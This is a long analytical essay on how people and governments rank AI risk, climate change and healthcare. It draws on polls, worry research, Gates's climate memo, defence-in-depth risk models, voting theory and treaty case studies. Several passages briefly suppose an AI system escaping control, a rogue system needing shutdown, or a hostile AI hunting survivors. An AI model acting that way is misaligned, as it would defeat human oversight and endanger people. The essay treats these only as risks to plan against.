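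People may also give less priority to dangers they can't control. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about it. For AI, the figures were 44% and 46%. Some believers may welcome divine judgement, but it is also hard to see how anyone could prevent it. In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, the psychologist Matthew Billet says belief in the end of the world is surprisingly common in America and significantly influences how people respond to global threats.

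People are more hopeful about climate change. In The Elders' survey, 64% thought a solution was achievable and 74% wanted their governments to be more ambitious. Those totals don't show whether optimism makes people want action, but people would have little reason to demand action on a problem they considered hopeless.

The period people have in mind also changes the order. Elsey and Moss asked about the next 100 years, Public First about the next five, and Pew about an election a month away. A person could sincerely answer "climate change" to the first question and "healthcare" to the last. Among experts, AI rose 25 places when the World Economic Forum extended its horizon from two years to ten. Some of that jump may reflect a belief that AI will become more powerful, but it also means that a body planning two years ahead will rank AI low even if its members expect it to be one of the worst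 problems of the next decade.

Opinion differs between rich and poor countries, which makes it hard to generalize about "the public". Public First found the most pessimism about AI's effect on society in the United States and Canada, and the most optimism in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Zhang and Johnson link this to fears for office jobs in rich countries and hopes of economic growth in poorer ones. Concern about climate change may follow the opposite pattern. In The Elders' survey, only 62% of Americans called it a significant threat, compared with an average of about 80% in the other four countries.

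The widest poll of priorities covered about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries between March and October 2025, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). Gallup's *The World’s Most Important Problem* (2026) reports that the economy was the most common answer in 71 of those countries. Work, politics and safety were the next most common themes worldwide. People in poorer countries were more likely to name the economy, while politics was more often the main concern in richer and more stable ones. Safety was the top concern in countries at war.

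Healthcare is not among those four leading themes, even though most people who lack good care live in poorer countries. They may be unhappy with their hospitals and still name another problem. For example, a father who sells his livestock to pay for his daughter's operation might well tell an interviewer that his country's biggest problem is the economy.

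## Does attention to one problem take it from the others?

Many disputes about priorities come from a fear that one problem will crowd out another. Critics of the 2023 statement on AI thought talk of extinction would distract people from the harm AI was already doing. When COVID-19 arrived, some people worried that everyone would forget about climate change. Bill Gates now argues that some climate projects take money from better uses, such as vaccines. These fears involve three resources: people's capacity for worry, the attention of the public and politicians, and money. The capacity for worry seems much less limited than the other two.

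### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. She called this the "finite pool of worry". If she was right, a campaign that made people more worried about AI would make them less worried about climate change, and a new disease would make them less worried about both.

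Early support came from a study by Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004), who asked farmers in Argentina to choose and manage crops in two imaginary seasons. Weber's *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?* (2010) reports that the farmers rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, the weather, the cost of supplies and crop prices. The second season differed from the first only in having a forecast of bad growing weather. The farmers worried more about the weather and less about politics, although the political risk hadn't changed. This fits the theory, but some farmers may have lowered their score for politics just to show that the weather now mattered more.

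Weber also points to the financial crisis. In April 2008, 47% of Americans called climate change a very serious problem, and by October 2009 only 35% did. People who feared for their jobs may have worried less about the climate as a result. But Barack Obama had also become president and was asking for a climate law, so some Republicans may have changed their answers for political reasons.

The pandemic allowed a much better test, because it gave almost everyone a large new worry at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 people in the UK in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Their answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was didn't change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the danger to themselves and their families,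 fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

Wildfires in Australia and large climate protests, which took place between the two surveys, could have raised concern about climate change while the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues checked whether people who had heard about these events had become more concerned than others, and found no significant link.

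Weber took part in a larger study, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), which tracked attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change, but they didn't worry about it less. An early version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses and found that people whose worry about COVID-19 grew tended to become more worried about climate change. Fear of one danger may put people in an anxious mood that makes them worry more about other dangers.

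*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence for the theory mixed and cites work in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts. A war may leave less room for other worries than a lockdown does. Evensen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that climate change had become a permanent worry for many British people by 2020. If so, newer worries, such as AI, might be easier to displace.

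### Do warnings about extinction distract people from AI's present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the United States.

Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a few opening lines. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how big their impact would be.

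The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests they ran.

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
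| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people take existential risk a little more seriously. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the figures in the last three rows should be negative, but only one is. That drop of 0.42 very nearly reached significance, so it would be wrong to ignore it, but the third experiment was larger and didn't reproduce it. In every group in that experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and thought immediate harm was more likely.

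These results are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments. A survey participant can give every danger a higher score, but an editor has one front page and a committee can hold only a limited number of hearings. Participants also read just five headlines, which is very different from years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the finding about individuals but says it leaves open how institutions set their agendas, hire experts and divide their funding.

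Some people think institutions are already distracted. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make its documented harms less visible. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

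A related complaint is that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and so leads to more harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT impressed people and attracted investment, and the rapid progress that followed made more people worry about extinction. That seems more plausible, since investors could try the product themselves. The paper concedes that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves, but they could do that without mentioning extinction.

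### Public and political attention

Attention seems to be limited. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) counted the links that Americans shared on Facebook. The median daily share of links mentioning climate change or global warming fell by 80%, from 0.25% before late March 2020 to 0.05% over the next four and a half months. The number of climate links fell too, so the drop wasn't just a result of people sharing more links about the pandemic. In the UK, Evensen and colleagues found that the share of tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, even though the people they surveyed were roughly as concerned about climate change as before.

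Americans began sharing climate links again that autumn, during record wildfires, and then lost interest. People can evidently stay worried about a problem for years while talking about it only when something happens. Politicians may respond more to what people are talking about than to what they would tell a pollster.

Healthcare and climate change competed for Congress's time in 2009. The Breakthrough Institute's *Of Course Prioritizing Climate Change Means Deprioritizing Other Things* quotes the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, who complained that year that Obama had put energy second on his list, "guaranteeing health care would occupy most of the year". Congress passed the health law in March 2010, but the Senate never voted on the climate bill. The bill might have failed anyway, since several senators from coal states opposed it and the country was recovering from a recession. Still,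 a president has limited time and goodwill for passing difficult laws, and Obama had used up a lot of both on healthcare.

The pandemic had a similar effect on diplomacy when governments postponed the November 2020 UN climate conference by a year. Small organisations also have to choose, as 80,000 Hours did when it decided to focus on AI.

Time that legislators spend on AI does not have to be taken from climate change or healthcare. They spend most of their time on other subjects, and a hearing on AI could just as easily replace one on fishing quotas. Attention to one of the three problems is most likely to reduce attention to the others when each needs a major law in the same year.

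### Bill Gates's memo

On 28 October 2025, shortly before the UN climate conference in Brazil, Gates published a memo, *Three tough truths about climate*. He wrote that climate change would have serious consequences, above all for people in the poorest countries, but "will not lead to humanity's demise". In his view, a "doomsday outlook" had led many climate campaigners to focus too much on near-term emissions targets. He wanted governments to judge climate projects by how much they improve people's lives, and not to cut health and development funds to pay for them.

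Gates was worried because Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, would have 25% less money over the next five years than over the previous five. By his figures, Gavi had spent $22 billion since 2000 and prevented 19 million deaths, or about $1,160 per life. In *Bill Gates calls for climate fight to shift focus from curbing emissions*, McDermott (2025) reports Gates's example of a project that shouldn't get aid money, which would spend several million dollars to eliminate 10,000 tons of emissions. If the project cost $3 million, the same money would save about 2,600 lives at Gavi's average price. Gavi's next $3 million might save fewer, because the remaining unvaccinated children are often harder to reach, but vaccines' advantage over the project would have to shrink enormously to change Gates's conclusion.

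He also told reporters that, given the choice, he would "let the temperature go up 0.1 degree to get rid of malaria". Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. Human-caused warming, which averaged about 1.2°C between 2016 and 2023, caused some 370,000 heat deaths a year, or about 31,000 for each tenth of a degree. On this crude count, ending malaria would save nearly 20 times as many lives each year as avoiding a tenth of a degree of warming.

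The calculation leaves out hunger, floods and disease, and the next tenth of a degree may well do more damage than the average tenth so far. *There's More Than Meets the Eye in Bill Gates's Climate Memo* (Worland, 2025) criticises Gates for ignoring tipping points, and a tenth of a degree that set one off could be far more harmful. Otherwise, Gates is probably right to prefer eradicating malaria to preventing a tenth of a degree of warming. But nobody can make that trade, because allowing the extra warming wouldn't eradicate malaria, and most of the money saved would belong to people who had no plans to spend it on malaria.

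Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist at Texas Tech University, objected that Gates was arguing against a prediction of human extinction that scientists had not made. She has a point, because even the researchers who want more study of the worst cases call extinction a possibility to investigate rather than a forecast. But many of the Britons surveyed in 2024 named climate change as a likely cause of extinction.

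Other scientists agreed with parts of the memo. Mike Hulme wrote in *‘Three Tough Truths About Climate’* that he fully agreed with Gates's three main points. McDermott quotes Kristie Ebi, a public health and climate scientist, who supported the focus on human health but thought Gates assumed clean technology would spread faster while everything else stayed the same. Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton University asked about the natural world, which Gates's standard of human welfare largely leaves out.

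### Does climate money come out of health budgets?

Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at Berkeley Earth, said he disagreed fundamentally with the idea that taking money from climate would free up a lot more for other programmes. "We don't necessarily live in a zero-sum world," he told reporters, according to e-mc2.gr's *Scientists criticize ‘straw man’ arguments in Bill Gates climate memo*. Gates answered that foreign aid budgets often do force a choice between climate and health.

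Most climate money could never have gone to health aid. Much of it is domestic investment that people expect to earn back. A pension fund that decided not to build a wind farm would look for another investment rather than give the money to Gavi.

In aid, however, money for one problem can come out of the money for others. The Breakthrough Institute cites a 2023 analysis by the charity CARE International, which found that rich countries take most of the public climate finance they report directly from their development aid budgets. If a government fixes its aid budget at $10 billion and then promises $2 billion of it for climate projects, only $8 billion is left for everything else, including clinics.

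CARE's finding doesn't show how much health programmes lost. A government may relabel a project it was already paying for, such as an irrigation scheme, as climate adaptation, or it may take the money from roads instead of health. To measure the trade-off, researchers would need to know what each government would have spent without its climate promises.

In *On the Gates climate memo*, published by Skeptical Science, Hausfather calls the dismantling of the US aid agency a humanitarian catastrophe and says he can see why Gates wants to move money to health, but he thinks Gates is mostly wrong to treat climate and health as rivals. The recent cuts in aid support Hausfather. The United States led them under President Donald Trump, who has called climate change a hoax and was not moving the money to climate projects. If climate spending were the main limit on health aid, a government hostile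 to climate spending should have had more money for vaccines.

Gates doesn't think these problems *should* be rivals. Worland reports that Gates spends a lot of time trying to persuade rich countries to be more generous, which he described as "a bit of a losing battle". His advice makes sense for an aid minister who can't change the size of the budget. Hausfather's view better suits a finance minister, who could raise the aid budget or cut something else. Jeffrey Sachs, quoted by McDermott, saw no reason to set poverty reduction against climate action at all. He is right about what the world can afford, but that doesn't much help an aid minister with a fixed budget.

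AI safety has taken little money from climate or healthcare work so far. Even if all of the $1.85 billion that its main funders expect to give in 2026 came out of health aid, the loss would be less than 5% of 2025 health aid. The choice is harder for a donor such as Coefficient Giving, which supports both AI safety and health.

### How the three problems affect one another

Climate change and healthcare access are connected problems, though separate budgets can obscure this. Warming makes people ill, and good healthcare reduces the number who die as a result. Gates notes that people caught in floods and storms are now usually more likely to die of a waterborne disease than to drown, because floodwater contaminates their drinking water. A clinic that can treat cholera therefore protects people from climate change, even if it is funded from a health budget. He also cites research from the University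 of Chicago's Climate Impact Lab in which projected climate deaths fell by more than half once the researchers accounted for economic growth in poor countries.

Gates's account of heat is more doubtful. He wrote that heat deaths had been falling for some time because more people could afford air conditioning. The Lancet Countdown's figures show them rising. Air conditioning may well have saved many people, but it hasn't kept up with rising temperatures and an ageing population.

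Climate policy can help or harm health. Burning less coal and oil would reduce deadly air pollution. But Gates describes a poor country where harvests collapsed and food prices soared after it banned synthetic fertiliser to cut emissions. He also says that pressure on development banks to stop financing fossil fuels has made it harder for poor countries to build power plants for homes and clinics, with almost no effect on global emissions.

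AI adds to emissions through the electricity data centres use. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Gates attributes 28% of global emissions to generating electricity. If data centres' electricity is about as polluting as the average, they cause roughly 0.4% of emissions (0.015 × 0.28), and AI accounts for only part of that. The share is small but growing, and a new data centre can matter a lot to a local grid that has to keep an old coal plant open to supply it.

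It is harder to say how much AI helps. Gates gives two examples from health and farming:

- **Ultrasound.** Devices that use AI let health workers scan pregnant women in places with few specialists. More scans don't automatically mean fewer deaths, though, just as more clinic births didn't in India. A scan that reveals a dangerous pregnancy helps only if somebody nearby can treat it.
- **Advice to farmers.** Farmers get planting advice by phone that AI has adapted to their soil and weather. Gates also reports that about 40 million Indian farmers received a text message in 2025 warning them that the monsoon would come early and then pause, and he says it saved millions of acres of crops. The number of messages is easy to count. To know how many crops they saved, researchers would have to compare these farmers with similar ones who got no warning.

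Gates also credits AI with speeding up work on vaccines and clean energy, but gives no figures. Data centres produce emissions now, while most of the reductions from better batteries or reactors would come later, if at all, so it would be a mistake to subtract one from the other and call AI good or bad for the climate.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present harms may also make other catastrophes more likely. Suppose fake videos of doctors convince millions of people to refuse a vaccine during a deadly pandemic. Reducing misinformation would then help with both a present harm and an existential risk. The paper doesn't estimate how large such effects are, but they give people on both sides of the AI debate some reason to support the same work.

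### Measures that help with several problems

If one measure helps with several problems, it matters less which of them ranks first. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, a paper by the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, is useful for finding such measures. It describes three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from becoming global. Resilience keeps some people alive and able to recover even after a global catastrophe.

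A danger has to get past all three layers to cause extinction, so its probability is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe then kills everyone or prevents a lasting recovery. For illustration, suppose that c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%. Then p is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

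Halving any one of the three numbers halves the risk. Reducing e from 5% to 2.5% does as much good as reducing c from 10% to 5%, even though the second change looks twice as large. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which number would be cheapest to halve. For a large asteroid, g is close to 100% because nobody can contain the damage after it hits, so it makes more sense to look for asteroids and store food. For most other dangers, each number gets more expensive to reduce as people use up the easy options, so a large budget should usually be split among all three, though a small one may be better spent on one.

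The table gives some examples. Healthcare appears through pandemics, since lack of care isn't itself an extinction risk.

| Layer | AI escaping control | Extreme climate change | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Testing systems before release | Cutting emissions | Securing laboratories |
| Response | Spotting a rogue system early and shutting it down | Early warnings and emergency food | Finding outbreaks through clinics |
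| Resilience | Hard to provide | Food reserves and heat-tolerant crops | Isolated, self-sufficient communities |

Each danger has to be prevented differently, but food reserves could help after a drought, a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war. Suppose three dangers each carry a 0.1% risk of extinction. A food reserve that reduced each risk by a fifth would remove 0.06 percentage points in total, while a specialised programme that halved one of them would remove 0.05. The reserve would reduce total risk slightly more, although it wouldn't be the best defence against any single danger.

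*No Place to Hide?*, a review of where people would be safest in a global catastrophe, also finds that some strengths help against many dangers. They include growing enough food at home, good government and not relying on a single supplier or power grid. But some of these conflict. A country that grows all its own food is safer if world trade collapses but more exposed if its own harvest fails. Australia did well against the widest range of dangers, but it would still need trade and help from other countries.

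*Extinction of the human species*, another review, argues that a civilisation that handles lesser catastrophes well will be better prepared for those that threaten extinction, because it will have more resources and be better at cooperating. That is plausible for pandemics and famines but less convincing for AI. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put a hostile AI among the dangers that deliberately try to reach everyone, and such a system could search for survivors in shelters. They also classed it as an "unseen" risk, one that the people creating it don't recognise. AI companies can no longer claim to be unaware of the risk, since several of their leaders signed the 2023 statement.

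Measures that help with more than one of these problems mostly help with climate change and healthcare. A clinic with its own solar power can treat heatstroke, report an unknown virus and stay open during a cyberattack on the grid, but it can't stop an AI system from escaping control. Most of the work to prevent that has to happen before the system is released, and it needs its own specialists and money.

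## Must people agree on priorities before governments can act?

Some people think governments won't fund the work of keeping AI systems under control until the public agrees that AI is among the top priorities. Others think governments can act once enough people accept a particular measure, however they rank the problems.

### The case for agreeing first

Politicians have little reason to spend time on a problem that voters rank low. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, apply this to AI, which most people want governments to regulate but few rank among the most important problems. They cite research suggesting that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions mainly determine policy. They expect American policy to favour speed over safety unless many more people demand otherwise, because the technology industry has a powerful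 lobby and the Trump administration is friendly to it.

To find out what might move people to demand it, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Of the six themes the messages covered, jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk came last.

A test like this always ranks one message last, so coming last doesn't prove that a message had no effect. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than writing to a legislator, and people in the researchers' focus groups rarely connected fears for their own jobs with political action. Even a campaign that succeeded by drawing on voters' anger about jobs might lead to grants for retraining, which would do nothing to stop an AI system from escaping control.

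Agreement on priorities matters more for budgets than for laws. A parliament can pass laws on both AI and hospitals in the same week, but it can spend a given billion dollars only once. If most members want that money to go to hospitals, it won't go to AI safety, even if they all think AI is dangerous.

Treaties also seem to need a shared sense of threat, because countries that sign them may have to give up something valuable. Suppose pausing AI development would cost each country $100 billion and a catastrophe would cost each $50 trillion. A country that thinks the pause would cut the risk by one percentage point expects to save $500 billion and should sign, but a country that thinks it would cut the risk by only 0.1 points expects to save $50 billion and should refuse. If the country that refuses goes on building more powerful systems, the other may decide to keep building them too.

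But each country only has to believe that this treaty's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, which is a much weaker condition than ranking AI above climate change or healthcare.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp argue on moral grounds for involving everyone. They think it is very dangerous to give "a tiny minority" privileged influence over the fate of the species. Most researchers who study existential risk work in Oxford, Cambridge or around San Francisco and depend heavily on very rich donors. Yet their ideas have reached the UN Secretary-General and a British prime minister. Such a group might decide that mass surveillance is justified if it prevents a catastrophe, while most people would rather accept the risk. Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to approve policies on existential risk, because those citizens will have to live with the results.

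They also expect larger and more varied groups to make better decisions, citing a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse team of problem-solvers does better than a team of the individually best ones. But everyone in that model has the same standard for a good solution. A diverse group may well be better at working out whether a safety test is reliable. The model doesn't show whether it would also be better at choosing between a safety test and a clinic, since people disagree about that partly because their standards differ.

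Cremer and Kemp's argument supports a democratic procedure, which doesn't require people to agree. An assembly can vote 60 to 40 and still make a legitimate decision, and procedures like voting exist because people disagree. Cremer and Kemp assume that most people would want to avoid extinction, but expect far more disagreement about which futures are worth protecting. If every decision went to a majority vote, however, problems that few people have heard of would get nothing, as AI safety would have 15 years ago.

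### Agreeing on what to do but not why

Judges disagree about basic values as much as anyone, but they have to decide many cases quickly and keep working together. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) argued that they manage this by agreeing on a result and a modest reason for it, and leaving the deeper questions alone. He called this an incompletely theorised agreement, meaning agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why.

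One of his examples is the protection of endangered species. Some people think we have duties to nature itself. Others want to keep ecosystems stable, or hope that an obscure plant will provide a medicine. They can all support the same law without settling whose reason is right.

Sunstein also quotes a remark by Justice Stephen Breyer that applies to lists of the world's problems. Breyer was explaining why the commission that wrote America's sentencing guidelines had relied on past practice instead of working out a rational scale of punishments. He suggested that people try ranking every crime by how much punishment it deserves, then compare lists with their friends. The lists wouldn't match, but the commission still produced guidelines.

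People can also agree on a general principle and disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion. Sunstein notes that American legislators have often managed to create regulatory agencies only by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving others to decide what those words mean. Such agreements are easier to reach because they postpone the argument. The judges in Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) instead turn to something more particular when they disagree about something abstract.

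Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI researchers who worry about harms AI is doing now and those who worry about much more capable systems. Stix and Maas recommend it where a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. For example, both groups might support rules against AI-generated disinformation, which does harm now and could make a later catastrophe worse. They think the groups could also cooperate on military AI, on tools governments might use to manipulate citizens, and on when researchers should hold back dangerous results.

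Stix and Maas support their case with three historical episodes. In the early 2000s a public quarrel divided nanotechnology researchers, and Stix and Maas think the field lost a chance to influence policy. Biologists worried about altering DNA did better when they met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and set shared safety standards. A group of natural and social scientists who opposed ballistic missile defences agreed closely on what they wanted, won over American officials and kept up links with Soviet scientists. The American and Soviet governments signed a treaty limiting such defences in 1972.

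Three episodes can't show how often cooperation works, especially since Stix and Maas chose them to illustrate the point. They also admit that these agreements can be brittle, and the missile treaty is an example. People who never settled why they supported a policy may not notice when their reasons no longer apply. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, when its leaders had come to care more about attacks from smaller states than about the balance with Moscow.

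Stix and Maas also worry that people who settle quickly on one policy may stop talking before they discover that they would all have preferred another. For example, both groups of AI researchers might back labels on AI-generated videos and never find out that both would rather have had independent tests of the most powerful systems. Stix and Maas also worry that the groups might agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI", which commits nobody to anything and hides the disagreement.

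The idea works less well for budgets than for rules. Sunstein was mainly describing judges, who have to decide cases but don't have to divide a budget among competing needs. He also accepts that broad principles should play a large part in democratic politics.

### Brief openings for new policies

Even a measure that nearly everyone could accept may wait for years. The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why in a 1984 book about the US federal government. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) reports that Kingdon thought a major policy change needs three things at once. People have to be paying attention to a problem, somebody has to have a workable proposal, and politicians need both a motive and an opportunity to adopt it.

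Public attention to a problem and proposals for solving it develop separately and at different speeds. Attention can jump to a problem overnight, for instance after an accident. A proposal usually takes much longer, because officials, academics and interest groups have to criticise and revise it until it looks workable, affordable and acceptable to voters. If they start only when the accident happens, attention will probably have moved on before they finish. Most opportunities to act pass before anyone uses them, and the people who succeed tend to have a proposal ready and wait for a problem they can attach it to.

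On this account, the attention a problem gets depends only loosely on how dangerous it is. Cairney and Zahariadis explain that a disaster is more likely to hold people's attention if it confirms a worry they already had, and that attention may last only when policymakers know that a solution exists. Nobody has offered voters a solution to the risks of AI, which might be one reason why many who say it could cause extinction don't treat it as a leading issue.

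DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, counted 334 journal articles that applied Kingdon's account between 2014 and 2022. They also report complaints that these articles use the same words to mean different things. An "opening" is easy to identify once a law has passed but much harder to predict. The account is therefore more useful as advice to prepare early than for predicting what governments will do.

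If Kingdon is right, most people don't have to put a problem first before a government acts on it. But a few people have to care about it years in advance, or there will be no proposal when the chance to act comes. Relying on so few people is in tension with Cremer and Kemp's fear of small groups. One way to reconcile the two is to let specialists draft proposals and leave elected bodies or citizens' assemblies to decide which to adopt.

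Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes between an issue reaching the agenda, a government adopting a policy, and officials carrying it out. An issue's prominence may help it reach the agenda but do little to ensure that officials carry out the policy.

### Why a shared ranking may not exist

So far we have assumed that people could agree on a ranking if they tried hard enough. But there may be no ranking that fits what most of them think, even if every one of them has a perfectly clear order in mind. Suppose that a parliament contains three groups of equal size:

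| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI | Climate change | Healthcare |
| B | Climate change | Healthcare | AI |
| C | Healthcare | AI | Climate change |

Groups A and C prefer AI to climate change, so AI wins that vote by two to one. Groups A and B prefer climate change to healthcare, and groups B and C prefer healthcare to AI. Parliament's majority preferences therefore form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785.

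A cycle lets whoever decides the order of the votes choose the winner, even if everyone votes honestly. If the chair first sets AI against climate change, AI wins and then loses to healthcare. If the chair starts with climate change against healthcare, climate change wins and then loses to AI. If the chair starts with healthcare against AI, healthcare wins and then loses to climate change.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this kind of trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered methods that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group. We might want such a method to meet four conditions:

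- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- If everyone prefers AI to climate change, the group's ranking puts AI above climate change.
- The group's order of AI and climate change depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they put healthcare.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's ranking.

Arrow proved that no method can meet all four.

When a group ranks priorities by adding up points, the order of two priorities can depend on whether a third is on the list. Suppose a committee of five gives two points to each member's first choice, one to the second and none to the third. Three members rank AI first, climate change second and healthcare third. The other two rank climate change first, healthcare second and AI third. AI gets 3 × 2 = 6 points. Climate change gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 and wins, even though three of the five members prefer AI to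 it. If the committee takes healthcare off the list and votes again, AI beats climate change by three votes to two, although no member has changed their mind about either.

Under Arrow's theorem, groups can still make decisions, and they can sometimes have a shared ranking. Cycles may be fairly rare. If every voter in a large electorate were equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, the chance of a cycle would be about 9%. If nobody put climate change last, there would be no cycle. Among American voters, healthcare would probably beat both AI and climate change, since it led in both parties in Pew's October poll. But officials can't assume that the public has a shared ranking.

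The theorem also covers only methods that use people's rankings alone. A committee could instead ask its members to score each problem from 0 to 10 and add the scores, which would reflect how strongly they feel. But the committee would have to assume that one member's 8 means the same as another's.

Dividing a budget doesn't require a full ranking. If groups A, B and C have $90 million between them, each could direct a third to its first choice. AI, climate change and healthcare would then get $30 million each, and the parliament wouldn't have to decide which comes first. A larger share for one problem also doesn't prove that it ranks higher. A city may spend more on roads than on its fire service without considering roads more important.

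The groups still have to agree on a rule for dividing the money. If they vote on the amounts, A and C can move the $30 million for climate change to AI, since both prefer AI. Then B and C can move all of AI's money to healthcare, and A and B can move all of that to climate change, which restarts the cycle. Legislatures usually avoid this by starting from last year's budget and arguing about fairly small changes. They can't do that with decisions that can't be divided, such as whether to let a company release a particular AI system.

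### Six policies compared

Real policies give some idea of how much agreement governments need. The judgements in the table are rough. "Agreement on priorities" means agreement on how the problem ranks against others.

| Policy | Agreement on priorities | Binding? | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal health coverage by 2030 (agreed 2015) | Absent, though all agreed on the goal | No | Far behind |
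| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Absent, though agreement on the danger grew after signing | Yes | Almost completely |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Absent, though most agreed on the danger first | Only in part | In part |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Absent | Yes | Enforcement has begun |
| California's frontier AI law (2025) | Absent | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| White House accord on AI (September 2026) | Absent | No | Too early to tell |

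In September 2015 all 193 members of the UN agreed to achieve universal health coverage by 2030. It was one of 169 targets they adopted together without ranking them. A finance minister could therefore support it without saying what he would cut to pay for it. In Sunstein's terms, governments agreed on a principle and left the hard decisions for later. WHO's coverage score is on course to reach only 74 out of 100 by 2030.

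A more specific promise doesn't guarantee success. In 2001 African leaders pledged in Abuja to spend at least 15% of their national budgets on health, but few of their countries have met that target.

Thailand did much better. Health officials there had spent years working out how to cover people without insurance. In the election of January 2001, Thaksin Shinawatra's party adopted the idea and promised treatment for 30 baht a visit, less than a dollar. The party won, and by the following year the scheme covered the whole country. This fits Kingdon's account closely, but it also supports the other side, because although Thai voters never had to rank healthcare against climate change, the government had to put healthcare near the top of its own list and keep paying for it.

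The Montreal Protocol is a good example of governments acting without waiting for agreement. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, might destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. When 24 countries and the European Community signed the protocol in September 1987, scientists hadn't settled what was causing the hole. Strong evidence that CFCs were responsible came over the next few months. In 1990 governments replaced their plan to halve CFC use with a complete phase-out and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes.

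The governments and companies that supported the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, had different reasons for taking part. American officials were worried about skin cancer, manufacturers wanted the same rules for their foreign competitors, and poorer countries wanted affordable refrigerators. Nobody had to say that ozone mattered more than poverty or nuclear war. The protocol was binding and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Every UN member eventually joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the substances it covers. When scientists detected new CFC emissions in 2018 and traced many of them to eastern China, the emissions soon fell again.

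The same may not hold for AI. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell substitutes instead. A company that gives up its most powerful AI system has nothing comparable to sell, and may lose its market to a rival.

Governments tried something close to the Montreal approach for climate change in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for rich countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement, each country instead chooses its own pledge. It must submit a new pledge every five years and report on its progress, but faces no penalty for missing its target. The International Court of Justice has since said that countries aren't free to pledge as little as they like.

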